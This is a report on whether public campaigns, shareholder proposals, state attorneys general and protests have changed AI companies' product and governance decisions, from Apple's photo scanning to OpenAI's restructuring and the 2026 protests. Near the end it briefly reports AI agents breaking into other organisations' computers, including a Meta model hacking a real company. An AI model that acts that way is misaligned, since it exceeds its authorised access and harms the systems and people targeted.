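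People elsewhere have stopped systems over harms that were still hypothetical. San Francisco's board of supervisors voted 8–1 in May 2019 to ban city agencies from using facial recognition, after a campaign by 26 local organisations. In October 2024 officials in Peculiar, a small town in Missouri, blocked a $1.5 billion data centre by removing data centres from the town's permitted land uses. A New Zealand minister halted a plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse. In each case politicians made the decision, and they could say no without giving up much that they already relied on. In March 2024 San Francisco voters partly undid the campaign's victory by approving a measure that lets the police adopt surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year.

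A dispute can also end quickly without a good result for the campaign. Thirteen of the 43 disputes ended in the year they began, but Pi and colleagues record no real change in three of those, including the pause letter.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

Companies have also given in to objections about harms that had not yet happened. On 5 August 2021 Apple announced three child safety features for the next versions of its operating systems in the United States. Parsons described them at the time in *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The controversial one would detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos stored on iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Software on the phone would turn each photo into a code, and Apple would compare it with codes supplied by a US child protection organisation, according to CNN's *Apple abandons controversial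 plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022).

Critics disliked the idea of a phone checking its owner's photos and feared that governments would make Apple search for other things, such as political material. Apple defended the plan at first and promised to refuse any such demand.

On 3 September, 29 days after the announcement, Apple postponed all three features, citing "feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others" (quoted in *Apple Delays Rollout of Controversial Child Safety Features to Make Improvements*, 2021). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, listed human rights activists, LGBTQ people and youth representatives among those who had objected. It welcomed the delay but wanted Apple to drop the plan. On the other side, Thorn (2021), a child safety group, said it was disappointed and asked for a detailed timeline.

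Apple released a milder feature that December, which warns children about nude images in their messages if parents turn it on. On 7 December 2022 it cancelled the photo scanning, citing "extensive consultation with experts" in a statement that Gizmodo reproduced. Pi and colleagues date the cancellation a year too late. Apple announced stronger encryption for iCloud at about the same time, so the cancellation may have been part of a wider decision to market its products as private.

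Apple explained its decision more fully the following summer. On 30 August 2023 the head of Heat Initiative, a new child safety campaign, wrote to Apple's chief executive asking him to revive the plan and telling him the campaign would go public in a week. Apple (2023) refused the next day, saying that scanning would give data thieves new openings and that searching for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". Critics had made very similar arguments in 2021, when Apple insisted that it could refuse government demands.

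That makes it more likely that the critics changed minds inside the company and didn't just embarrass it, though an executive who had dropped the plan for commercial reasons might have used their argument afterwards. Heat Initiative made a clear demand and set a deadline, in line with the theory of private threats, but it did so nearly nine months after Apple had cancelled the plan and built its public position around privacy.

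In June 2026 the UK government revived the issue by giving companies three months to add protections that stop children from viewing or sharing nude images on their devices, or face legislation and possible fines. The messaging service Signal objects that this would mean scanning people's phones, according to Help Net Security's *Apple expands what parents can block, approve, and limit*.

### Microsoft's Recall

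Recall is a Windows feature that takes regular snapshots of the screen so that users can search for things they have seen. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June with a new range of computers called Copilot+ PCs. The snapshots would stay on the user's computer, but anyone who broke into it might find a searchable record of nearly everything the user had looked at.

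On 7 June, 18 days after announcing Recall, Microsoft changed the design. Recall would be off by default, users would have to prove they were present before searching it, and the snapshots would have an extra layer of encryption. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) attributes the changes to a "clear signal" the company heard before anyone could use the product. On 13 June, five days before the launch, Microsoft removed Recall from the release and said volunteer testers would get it first.

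Microsoft didn't name its critics, but The Verge attributes the delay to security experts' concerns. Microsoft had also called security its top priority in early May, so an insecure new product would have been especially embarrassing. The company's own testers may have found problems too. But Microsoft probably wouldn't have changed the default setting less than two weeks before launch if nobody outside had complained.

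ITPro's *Windows Recall is launching in October* reported that Microsoft now planned a test version for October and still intended to bring Recall to all Copilot+ PCs. Microsoft missed that date too. The first testers received Recall on 22 November, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). By then users could remove it completely, as Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers* noted. An update in spring 2025 began the rollout to ordinary users, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft releases KB5055627 update to start the rollout of Recall*.

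People who wanted a safer Recall got much of what they asked for, but Microsoft only delayed the product by about ten months, which wouldn't have satisfied anyone who wanted it cancelled. Under Chappidi and Singh's rules, Recall wouldn't count as abandoned, because Microsoft brought it back.

### Does an announcement open a window?

Apple and Microsoft both changed their plans within a month of announcing them and before most customers could use the product. Critics could examine the companies' descriptions while engineers could still change the design. Apple had published a technical paper on how its photo matching worked. If either company had released its product the day it was announced, critics would have made the same arguments about a system already running on people's devices.

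An announcement normally makes a delay more harmful to the company, but the harm was probably modest here because Apple could release its operating systems without photo scanning and Microsoft could sell its computers without Recall. A company whose whole product was in dispute would have had much more to lose, so these cases are better evidence about removing a feature than about stopping a launch.

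Critics can sometimes stop a system even after a surprise launch. In November 2022 Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists, and took it down within three days. Lee-Luda lasted less than three weeks. Both ran on their developers' own computers, so the developers could switch them off. Developers can't do that once people have downloaded a model, because those people keep their copies. Withdrawal is also slow when an agency has reorganised its work around an algorithm, as in Idaho. An early announcement helps critics most in cases like these, where a release is hard to undo.

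The Apple and Recall cases are famous because the companies backed down. Many other companies have presumably announced products, heard objections and launched on schedule. A fair test would take every AI product announced at least a few weeks before release, record which ones drew organised objections, and compare their outcomes with those of similar products released without warning. Even then, the comparison could be biased because companies choose what to announce. A company that expects objections may prefer to release without warning, especially if critics have often succeeded in the weeks after other announcements.

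Even if a company announces early, critics may have little time to respond. Recall's critics had 29 days from the announcement to the planned launch, and Microsoft made its first changes after 18 days. Security experts could respond that quickly because they already knew how to look for weaknesses in such products. A group that needed two months to find experts and agree on a demand would still have been preparing when Microsoft took Recall out of the launch.

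## Have outsiders changed corporate decisions at AI companies?

Apple and Microsoft could have ignored the people who objected to photo scanning and Recall. Outsiders have more influence if they can persuade someone with formal power over a company, such as its shareholders or a regulator. Shareholders of the big technology companies vote on AI every year, so far with little effect. A campaign over OpenAI's corporate restructuring was more successful. Two state attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. Before agreeing not to, they obtained several things that campaigners had asked them for.

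### Shareholder votes on AI

In 2026 the number of shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures for the first time. Average support for them fell to 7.6%, from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote.

Proposals resubmitted for a second year did about as well as in their first. The figures below come from Glass Lewis, Microsoft (2025) and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of Alphabet's filings.

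| Company | Subject of the requested report | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Data used to train AI | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Alphabet | Climate goals and data centres' energy use | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Amazon | Climate goals and data centres' energy use | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Meta | Data used to train AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Microsoft | Checks on customers who may abuse human rights | 26.3% | Vote due on 8 December |

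Shareholder support for proposals depends heavily on the subject. At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, 27.5% of votes favoured a report on the company's data operations in "human rights hotspots", while 0.7% favoured one on censorship by generative AI. At Apple, a request from the union federation AFL-CIO for a report on the company's use of AI won 37.5% of votes in February 2024. A year later, Apple shareholders also rejected a proposal about the data the company acquires for AI.

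At Alphabet and Meta, a shareholder proposal cannot pass if the founders oppose it. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and directors and executives own nearly all of them. These shares make up 6.9% of the company but carry 58.9% of the votes. In June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders cast about 12.4 billion votes, and nearly 8.4 billion of those could have come from Class B shares. If every other voter had backed the proposal on AI training data, it would still have received only about 32% of the vote. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 61% of its votes, and all ten shareholder proposals there failed in 2026, according to Barchart.

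Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of share. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that if all Class B votes opposed the proposal on AI training data, 37.6% of the other votes supported it. This is the maximum, because any Class B votes in favour would mean that fewer of the supporting votes came from other shares. On the same assumption, about 96% of the other votes supported giving every share one vote, but that proposal also failed.

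Founder control also makes it harder to resubmit a proposal. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may leave out a proposal if shareholders have voted on the same subject in the past five years and the latest attempt got less than 5% after one vote, 15% after two or 25% after three. The Alphabet analysis treats the AI data proposal as eligible to return in 2027, but the proposal got 12.2% on its second vote, which is below the 15% threshold. Alphabet could therefore exclude a request that perhaps a third of its outside shareholders support.

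Founders' voting control can't fully explain why AI proposals fail, because they also fail at Amazon and Microsoft, where every share has one vote. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta argued that they already disclosed enough about their climate commitments, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

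### Concessions before the vote

Many successful shareholder proposals never reach a vote, so low support might hide private settlements. There are few signs of such settlements over AI. Sponsors withdrew three of the proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025, but Glass Lewis doesn't report what, if anything, they received in return.

The Alphabet analysis credits one proposal with getting the company to act before the vote. A Canadian church pension plan wanted the audit committee's charter to cover oversight of AI. Alphabet opposed this in 2026, partly on the ground that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee the previous October. But sponsors had until about the end of December to file for the 2026 meeting, so the committee may well predate the proposal. The pension plan also hadn't asked for a new committee.

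Microsoft made a clearer concession in September 2026, although it concerned shareholder rights and not AI. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group that also sponsors the proposals on AI training data, settled with the company over access to the ballot (Mr. CorpGov, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, even if the SEC abolishes the federal rule (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026). The filing deadline for Microsoft's 2026 meeting fell in late June, nearly three months before the SEC published its plan, so NLPC had already made its demand when the plan made it urgent.

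Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how hard it is to credit a shareholder vote with changing a company's decision. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees and others protested that summer. In September, after a review, Microsoft cut the unit off from some cloud and AI services. Shareholders voted more than two months later. Two human rights proposals each won over a quarter of the vote, a result GeekWire linked to the controversy. Sponsors had filed them by the summer and may have added to the pressure, but the journalists' evidence seems to have mattered most.

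Wealthier shareholders have since joined the sponsors of the proposal on human rights checks. Together they hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). They published their case on 26 October 2026, six weeks before the meeting, when shareholders could still be deciding how to vote.

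### A harder ballot to get onto

In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals from its ballot. SEC staff sided with the company on five, sponsors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026, when the staff no longer judged most disputes over exclusion, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. That is a small sample, and the staff might have allowed some of those exclusions anyway. Alphabet sent only one exclusion notice under the new policy, and Meta sent none.

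*SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) notes that only six sponsors went to court over the exclusion of a shareholder proposal in the 2026 season. The number of proposals filed at US companies also fell, from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

If the SEC rescinds the rule as planned, a second change would weaken proposals that sponsors raise at the meeting without getting them on the company's ballot. Management could cast a shareholder's proxy vote on such a proposal unless that shareholder ticked a box to prevent it. McRitchie, who opposes the plan, points out that shareholders who did nothing would be treated as consenting. The SEC argues that companies need this flexibility because sponsors may raise more such proposals once the rule is gone.

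### Do Anthropic and OpenAI have public shareholders?

Anthropic may now have public shareholders. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to XTB's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a broker's guide for British investors. OpenAI announced its own confidential filing in June because it expected the news to leak (Fortune, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). It hadn't chosen a date and warned that a listing "may be a while", according to Verdict.

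Even if the XTB account is right, small investors won't be able to put proposals on Anthropic's ballot soon. Rule 14a-8 requires a proposal's sponsor to have owned at least $25,000 of the company's shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. Somebody who bought shares on the first day of trading would qualify in November 2027 at the earliest, and the rule may no longer exist by then.

### Amazon's facial recognition

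In the best-known case of shareholders pressing an AI company, Amazon changed course after the shareholders had lost their vote. Amazon sold a facial recognition service called Rekognition to police forces. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and dozens of other groups asked it to stop selling the service to governments. That July the ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the threshold for a match too low.

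Shareholders then filed two proposals for Amazon's 2019 meeting. Amazon asked SEC staff to let it exclude them, and the staff refused. Under the process in place in 2026, Amazon could have excluded them on its own judgement. On 22 May 2019, a proposal to halt sales of the technology to governments won 2.4% of the vote, and a proposal for an independent study won about 27.5%. Shareholders voted down further requests about the technology on 27 May 2020.

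Two weeks later, on 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, but the vote clearly didn't persuade it to do so. A Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, a Black man, two days before the 2020 meeting, and huge protests against police racism followed. On 8 June IBM said it would leave the general facial recognition business, and Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill. Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to write rules for the technology.

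This looks much like a policy window in Kingdon's sense. The killing and the protests drew attention to policing, and campaigners had spent two years preparing a specific request that a company could adopt in a day. They could also cite a test, published by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini in January 2019, in which Rekognition misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women about 31% of the time. Without this work, Amazon might have responded to the protests with a donation and left Rekognition alone. But the shareholder proposals don't deserve much of the credit, because the ACLU, researchers and Amazon's own employees were pressing the same point.

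The moratorium was also limited. It did not cover other government agencies, and Amazon let groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children keep using the service. In 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely, so it outlasted the protests that had prompted it.

### OpenAI's plan of December 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and was entitled to any profits above a cap.

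On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would receive shares and run charitable programmes in areas such as health and education, but would no longer control the business.

OpenAI's restructuring plan gave outsiders an unusual opportunity. The nonprofit was a Delaware corporation with assets in California, and the attorneys general of those states have a duty to protect charitable assets. In practice, OpenAI could not go ahead if either of them objected. Campaigners therefore knew who could stop the plan and, for most of 2025, that the decision was still open. They don't know either of these things about most model releases.

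The attorneys general of California and Delaware were both involved from the start. California's Rob Bonta asked OpenAI for information early in December 2024, before the company published its restructuring plan. By the end of that month, Delaware's Kathleen Jennings had told a federal court that she was reviewing the plan. Outsiders may still have contributed to the officials' involvement. In January 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen had urged Bonta to examine OpenAI's charitable status.

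### The letters and the reversal

In early 2025 a coalition of California charities and community groups, which became known as EyesOnOpenAI, pressed the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. On 11 April twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers, academics, nonprofits and former OpenAI staff, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware on 17 April. Ten signatories had worked at OpenAI, and three others, Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton, had won Nobel prizes. They asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI and to stop its restructuring so that the nonprofit would keep control.

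They argued mainly that no price could make up for the loss of control. A charity can use its assets only for its own purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI safe and beneficial, and spending money on hospitals would not serve it. They compared giving up control to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

OpenAI argued that it couldn't compete without a more familiar structure. Its rivals could offer ordinary shares to investors and staff, and some of OpenAI's investors could take back their money, with interest, if it failed to simplify its finances. The signatories replied that investors' dislike of profit caps didn't explain why the nonprofit had to give up control.

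On 5 May, 18 days after the date of the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. OpenAI still planned to form the new corporation and drop the profit caps, which it thought unsuitable for a world with many strong AGI companies.

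The critics wanted stronger guarantees. On 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that "control" might mean only the right to elect directors. Those directors would still have to balance the mission against profit, and only shareholders could sue them for neglecting the mission. The group asked for a clause in the new company's founding certificate that put the mission first. To enforce it, they wanted either strong powers for the nonprofit, including the right to fire directors and executives, or equally independent oversight.

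### Subpoenas to critics

While the attorneys general were considering the plan, OpenAI used its defence against Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. One was Encode, an AI policy group whose lawyer, Nathan Calvin, had signed both letters. In October 2025 Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that August with a subpoena that covered private messages about a California AI safety bill.

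Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode denied that Musk was funding it. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

Answering a subpoena may take a small organisation weeks and a lot of money, which makes campaigning more expensive whether or not the company learns anything. The subpoenas aren't evidence that the campaign was working, because companies in a lawsuit often demand documents from people who have taken the other side, and OpenAI also subpoenaed groups with little influence over the two officials.

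### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the two had obtained. The table compares the group's main requests in April and May with the result.

| Request while approval was pending | Result in October 2025 |
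|---|---|
| Put the mission above profit in all decisions | Directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions |
| Let the nonprofit fire directors and executives | It alone appoints directors and it can remove them, but so can a two-thirds vote of shareholders, within limits |
| Let the attorneys general enforce the mission | They oversee the nonprofit's remaining powers and can enforce the 20 conditions |
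| Keep the promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and to help it | The company adopted the Charter containing the promise, but not in its founding certificate |
| Require a majority of directors without a financial interest | A majority must be independent, in the board's own judgement |
| Keep the cap on investors' profits | Not granted |
| Reserve AGI for the nonprofit | Not granted |

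The group got part of what it wanted on five requests and nothing on two. The most important result for model releases is that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair must be a nonprofit director who isn't on the company's board.

The figure of 20 makes the change sound larger than it was. OpenAI had already said in May that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the new company would share its mission. The safety committee existed before the restructuring, and the agreement largely preserves its powers. The outcome was a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, as Not For Private Gain concluded, but the nonprofit lost the control it previously had over most of the business. Public Citizen called the restructuring "impermissible".

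The nonprofit's stake also grew, from a reported $30 billion in January 2025 to about $130 billion, or 26% of the company. Part of that growth came from OpenAI's rising value. The $30 billion represented between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used, and the same share would have been worth about $45 billion to $95 billion by October. The remaining $35 billion to $85 billion must have another explanation. The attorneys general may have bargained for it, but Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets in February had also made a low valuation hard to defend.

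### How much did the campaign contribute?

OpenAI and the campaigners agree that the company changed its plan after talking to the attorneys general. OpenAI also credited civic leaders in May, which is some evidence that the campaign influenced the decision, although a company would rather say it had listened to the community than that it feared a lawsuit.

The dates offer little evidence that the April letter changed OpenAI's decision. Both official inquiries were under way more than three months before the letter. The decision came 18 days after it, which is a short time for a board to rethink its whole corporate structure, so OpenAI may have been close to deciding already. The requests of 12 May are more likely to have made a difference, because they came over five months before the settlement.

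Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring but offered an early trial. OpenAI won the case shortly before it filed for a listing in June 2026, but nobody could have been sure of that in May 2025. A plan that kept the nonprofit in control was easier to defend in court, so OpenAI had a reason to choose one even without any letters.

The plan came about because investors wanted a simpler company, but their desire to have it soon also gave the attorneys general bargaining power. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. As that date approached, delay became more expensive for OpenAI, and the attorneys general could ask for more. Because the deadline was public, campaigners could see that the officials' bargaining power would grow during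 the year.

The officials also had their own safety concerns. In September 2025, after reports of deaths connected with chatbots, they wrote to OpenAI about ChatGPT's dangers to children and made clear that this mattered to their review. These concerns could explain why they insisted on control over safety decisions but let OpenAI remove the profit caps.

The best evidence that the campaign had an effect is that the outcome matches some of its specific proposals. Many people would have thought to ask that the mission come first, but far fewer would have thought of the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer project, which the signatories had raised in April. A lawyer in Jennings's office later told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain. The attorneys general also used the company's founding certificate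 to protect the mission, as the group had proposed in May, but only on safety and security. Still, experienced lawyers could have found both ideas in public documents without the campaign's help.

The most likely explanation is that the campaign helped the attorneys general decide what to ask for, and that OpenAI agreed because the attorneys general could take it to court. The campaigners could not have forced any of these terms on the company themselves. But two busy state offices had to understand an unusual corporate structure, and through their letters the campaigners provided legal arguments, specific questions and former employees who knew how the company worked.

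### The concessions in 2026

Some of the conditions set deadlines or schedules. The nonprofit had to appoint a second director from outside the company's board within a year, by late October 2026, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least annually. Senior executives must be available to meet with staff of the attorneys general every quarter. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights.

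It is much harder to tell from outside whether the safety committee has changed any decision about a model in 2026. Its exact powers partly depend on a September 2024 document that was still unpublished when the campaigners wrote their assessment. The conditions they describe don't oblige OpenAI to announce when the committee delays a release. The committee could have an effect without using its veto if executives test a model more carefully because they expect the committee to question them. It could also approve everything, since most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the settlement.

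A stock market listing would put new pressure on the arrangement. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the nonprofit holds 26% of the shares, removing a director it supports would require the votes of just over 90% of the other shares. If new shares reduced its stake to 20%, about 83% would be enough. The nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

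## Have campaigns changed the release of AI models?

Most campaigns to make an AI company hold back a model, or test it first, have won attention, and one or two may have changed how a company tests its models. These campaigns rarely have allies as powerful as the attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI over its restructuring, who could have taken the company to court. Paying customers who wanted an old model back brought about the fastest change to a release. The largest change is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model, but nobody has shown that protesters caused it.

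In many of these cases, people protest and some weeks later the company does something the protesters like. This is weak evidence that the protest influenced the company, because AI companies announce something almost every week.

### The pause letter of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the developers didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

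No major developer announced a pause. In April OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI had listened to the letter. Altman was correcting an early version of it, which had said that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and he was otherwise rather dismissive of the letter.

The letter came too late for GPT-4, but by Altman's account it was early for GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than two years later, so the timing wasn't obviously the problem. The signatories had little leverage over a company that refused, and a company that stopped alone would have lost ground to its rivals. The letter therefore asked all of them to stop together, but nobody could organise that. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

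The letter did much better at drawing attention. In November 2026, the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) still linked to it as an example of long-standing calls for the industry to slow down. Some of that attention may have helped later campaigns. But ChatGPT had already made AI a subject of public debate, so it is hard to say how much the letter added.

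### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had tested them. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page card that one AI governance expert called "meager". Google described the March version as a preview and said in May that a fuller report would come with the final version. A longer report appeared in late June.

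PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a moratorium on the most advanced AI, held a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June, its biggest until then. It asked Google for three things:

- to count a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- to publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models;
- to state, for each release, which government agencies and other outsiders tested the model, and when.

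These requests were modest for a group whose ultimate aim is a moratorium, since Google could have agreed to all three without cancelling anything. The protesters were asking the company to keep a promise it had already made, so they didn't have to convince it that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. PauseAI accepted that current models couldn't cause mass destruction, but argued that companies should get used to keeping such promises before the risks grew.

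The protest took place 97 days after the release. Google had already promised the longer report in May, so the protest probably didn't produce it. PauseAI writes that Google published the earlier, short card "under pressure". That is plausible, because critics had complained about the missing card, but Google might have published one anyway.

On 29 August, PauseAI's UK branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians. The group's members had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. The letter contained the same three requests. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its commitments, but didn't agree to any of the requests.

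The letter does seem to have led Google to disclose one fact. Google had earlier refused to tell Fortune whether governments had tested the model. When Time magazine covered the letter, Google said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but only after the release. This met part of the third request, at least for one model. The journalist's questions also mattered, but Time might not have published an article without the letter.

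### Earlier access to Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, 81 days after the letter, and said it had given the UK institute early access. PauseAI UK called this notable in a review of its first year, and seems to claim part of the credit. The letter came five months too late to influence the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in time for Gemini 3 Pro. Giving a government institute a model some weeks sooner is also a fairly small concession for a company, so the letter could well have had an effect.

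Neither Google nor the institute seems to have explained the change in public. In its launch announcement, Google described the early access as part of its most thorough safety evaluation so far and didn't mention the letter. That silence is only slight evidence against PauseAI UK's view, since companies don't often credit people who accuse them of breaking promises.

Google may have had other reasons to give the institute early access, however. A month before the letter, it had said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should usually bring in independent outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic had also let the UK institute test some of their models before release in 2024, so Google may just have been catching up with its rivals. If Google's staff had already arranged the early access before 29 August,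 the letter made no difference, but only people at Google or the institute would know whether they had.

PauseAI UK says the letter also helped to establish its voice in British AI policy. Several of the MPs who signed it spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that the group helped to organise in December. This fits the model of Fioretti and colleagues, in which a little-known group first gains attention and later tries to use it.

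### Hunger strikes in September 2025

In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an American activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop developing ever more powerful AI, and asked to meet its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. His demand was narrower: he wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing new frontier models if the other leading companies did the same.

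Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Reichstadter after about a month. Newspapers and technology sites covered the strikes, but neither company agreed to the demands. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, while Reichstadter was still outside its offices. The company had probably finished training the model by the time he began, four weeks earlier, but his demand was so broad that starting sooner would hardly have helped.

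Trazzi's demand was much easier to meet, since a conditional promise requires no action until everybody else makes one too. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to it, and he said he thought so. His answer resembles the promise Trazzi had asked for, but it did not commit the company. Hassabis had also long argued for international coordination, so he might have said the same without the hunger strike.

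### Why did GPT-4o come back so quickly?

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users liked GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some treated it as a companion. They complained on Reddit and elsewhere, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again, and it was back within days.

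There is little doubt that users caused the reversal. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had underestimated how much some people valued GPT-4o, and nothing else in those 24 hours would explain the change. The users acted after the release, but OpenAI could undo its decision almost at once.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back quickly partly because doing so was easy and inexpensive. It had already trained and tested the model and still offered it to software developers, so it mainly had to put an option back in a menu. Limiting the model to subscribers kept down the cost of running it. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-5, so it gave up very little of its plan.

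But how easy a request is to grant can't be the whole explanation. PauseAI's three requests to Google were also easy to grant, and Google accepted none of them. ChatGPT's users could stop paying OpenAI that month, whereas PauseAI's supporters mostly couldn't do the same to Google. The users were also asking OpenAI to sell them more of its products, which appealed to its commercial interest. Safety campaigners usually ask a company to sell less or to sell later, so they have to overcome that interest.

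Later events support this reading. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Keeping the model in the menu was still technically easy, but far fewer customers were likely to leave over its removal. By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits from users and bereaved families alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to delusions and suicides.

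The users' victory lasted about six months. In August 2025 Altman had promised plenty of notice before any retirement, but subscribers got 15 days. Pi and colleagues found that successes in disputes over AI are often partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to treat the period after a concession as a separate stage that needs continued pressure.

### The protests of 2026

Public pressure on AI companies grew in the summer of 2026. On 11 July hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Hunter reported in *Photos* (2026) for the news site Mission Local. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, then broke into other organisations' computers in a series of incidents. In August, after a Meta model hacked a real company, the campaign group WeMove Europe started a petition with PauseAI. The organisers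 counted the hack as the third such case in a few weeks. *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (WeMove Europe, 2026) calls for companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before building or releasing them, and for a temporary pause on the most powerful AI.

The organisers addressed it to the European Commission, the European Parliament and EU member states, not to Meta. The largest protest of the autumn, a walkout on 20 October, also had a political target. Activists rallied in 50 US cities and college campuses to demand rules from Congress and a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to *Freeze AI Now* (2026), a report by the city's public broadcaster, KQED. Irreplaceable, the nonprofit that organised the walkout, had existed only since August.

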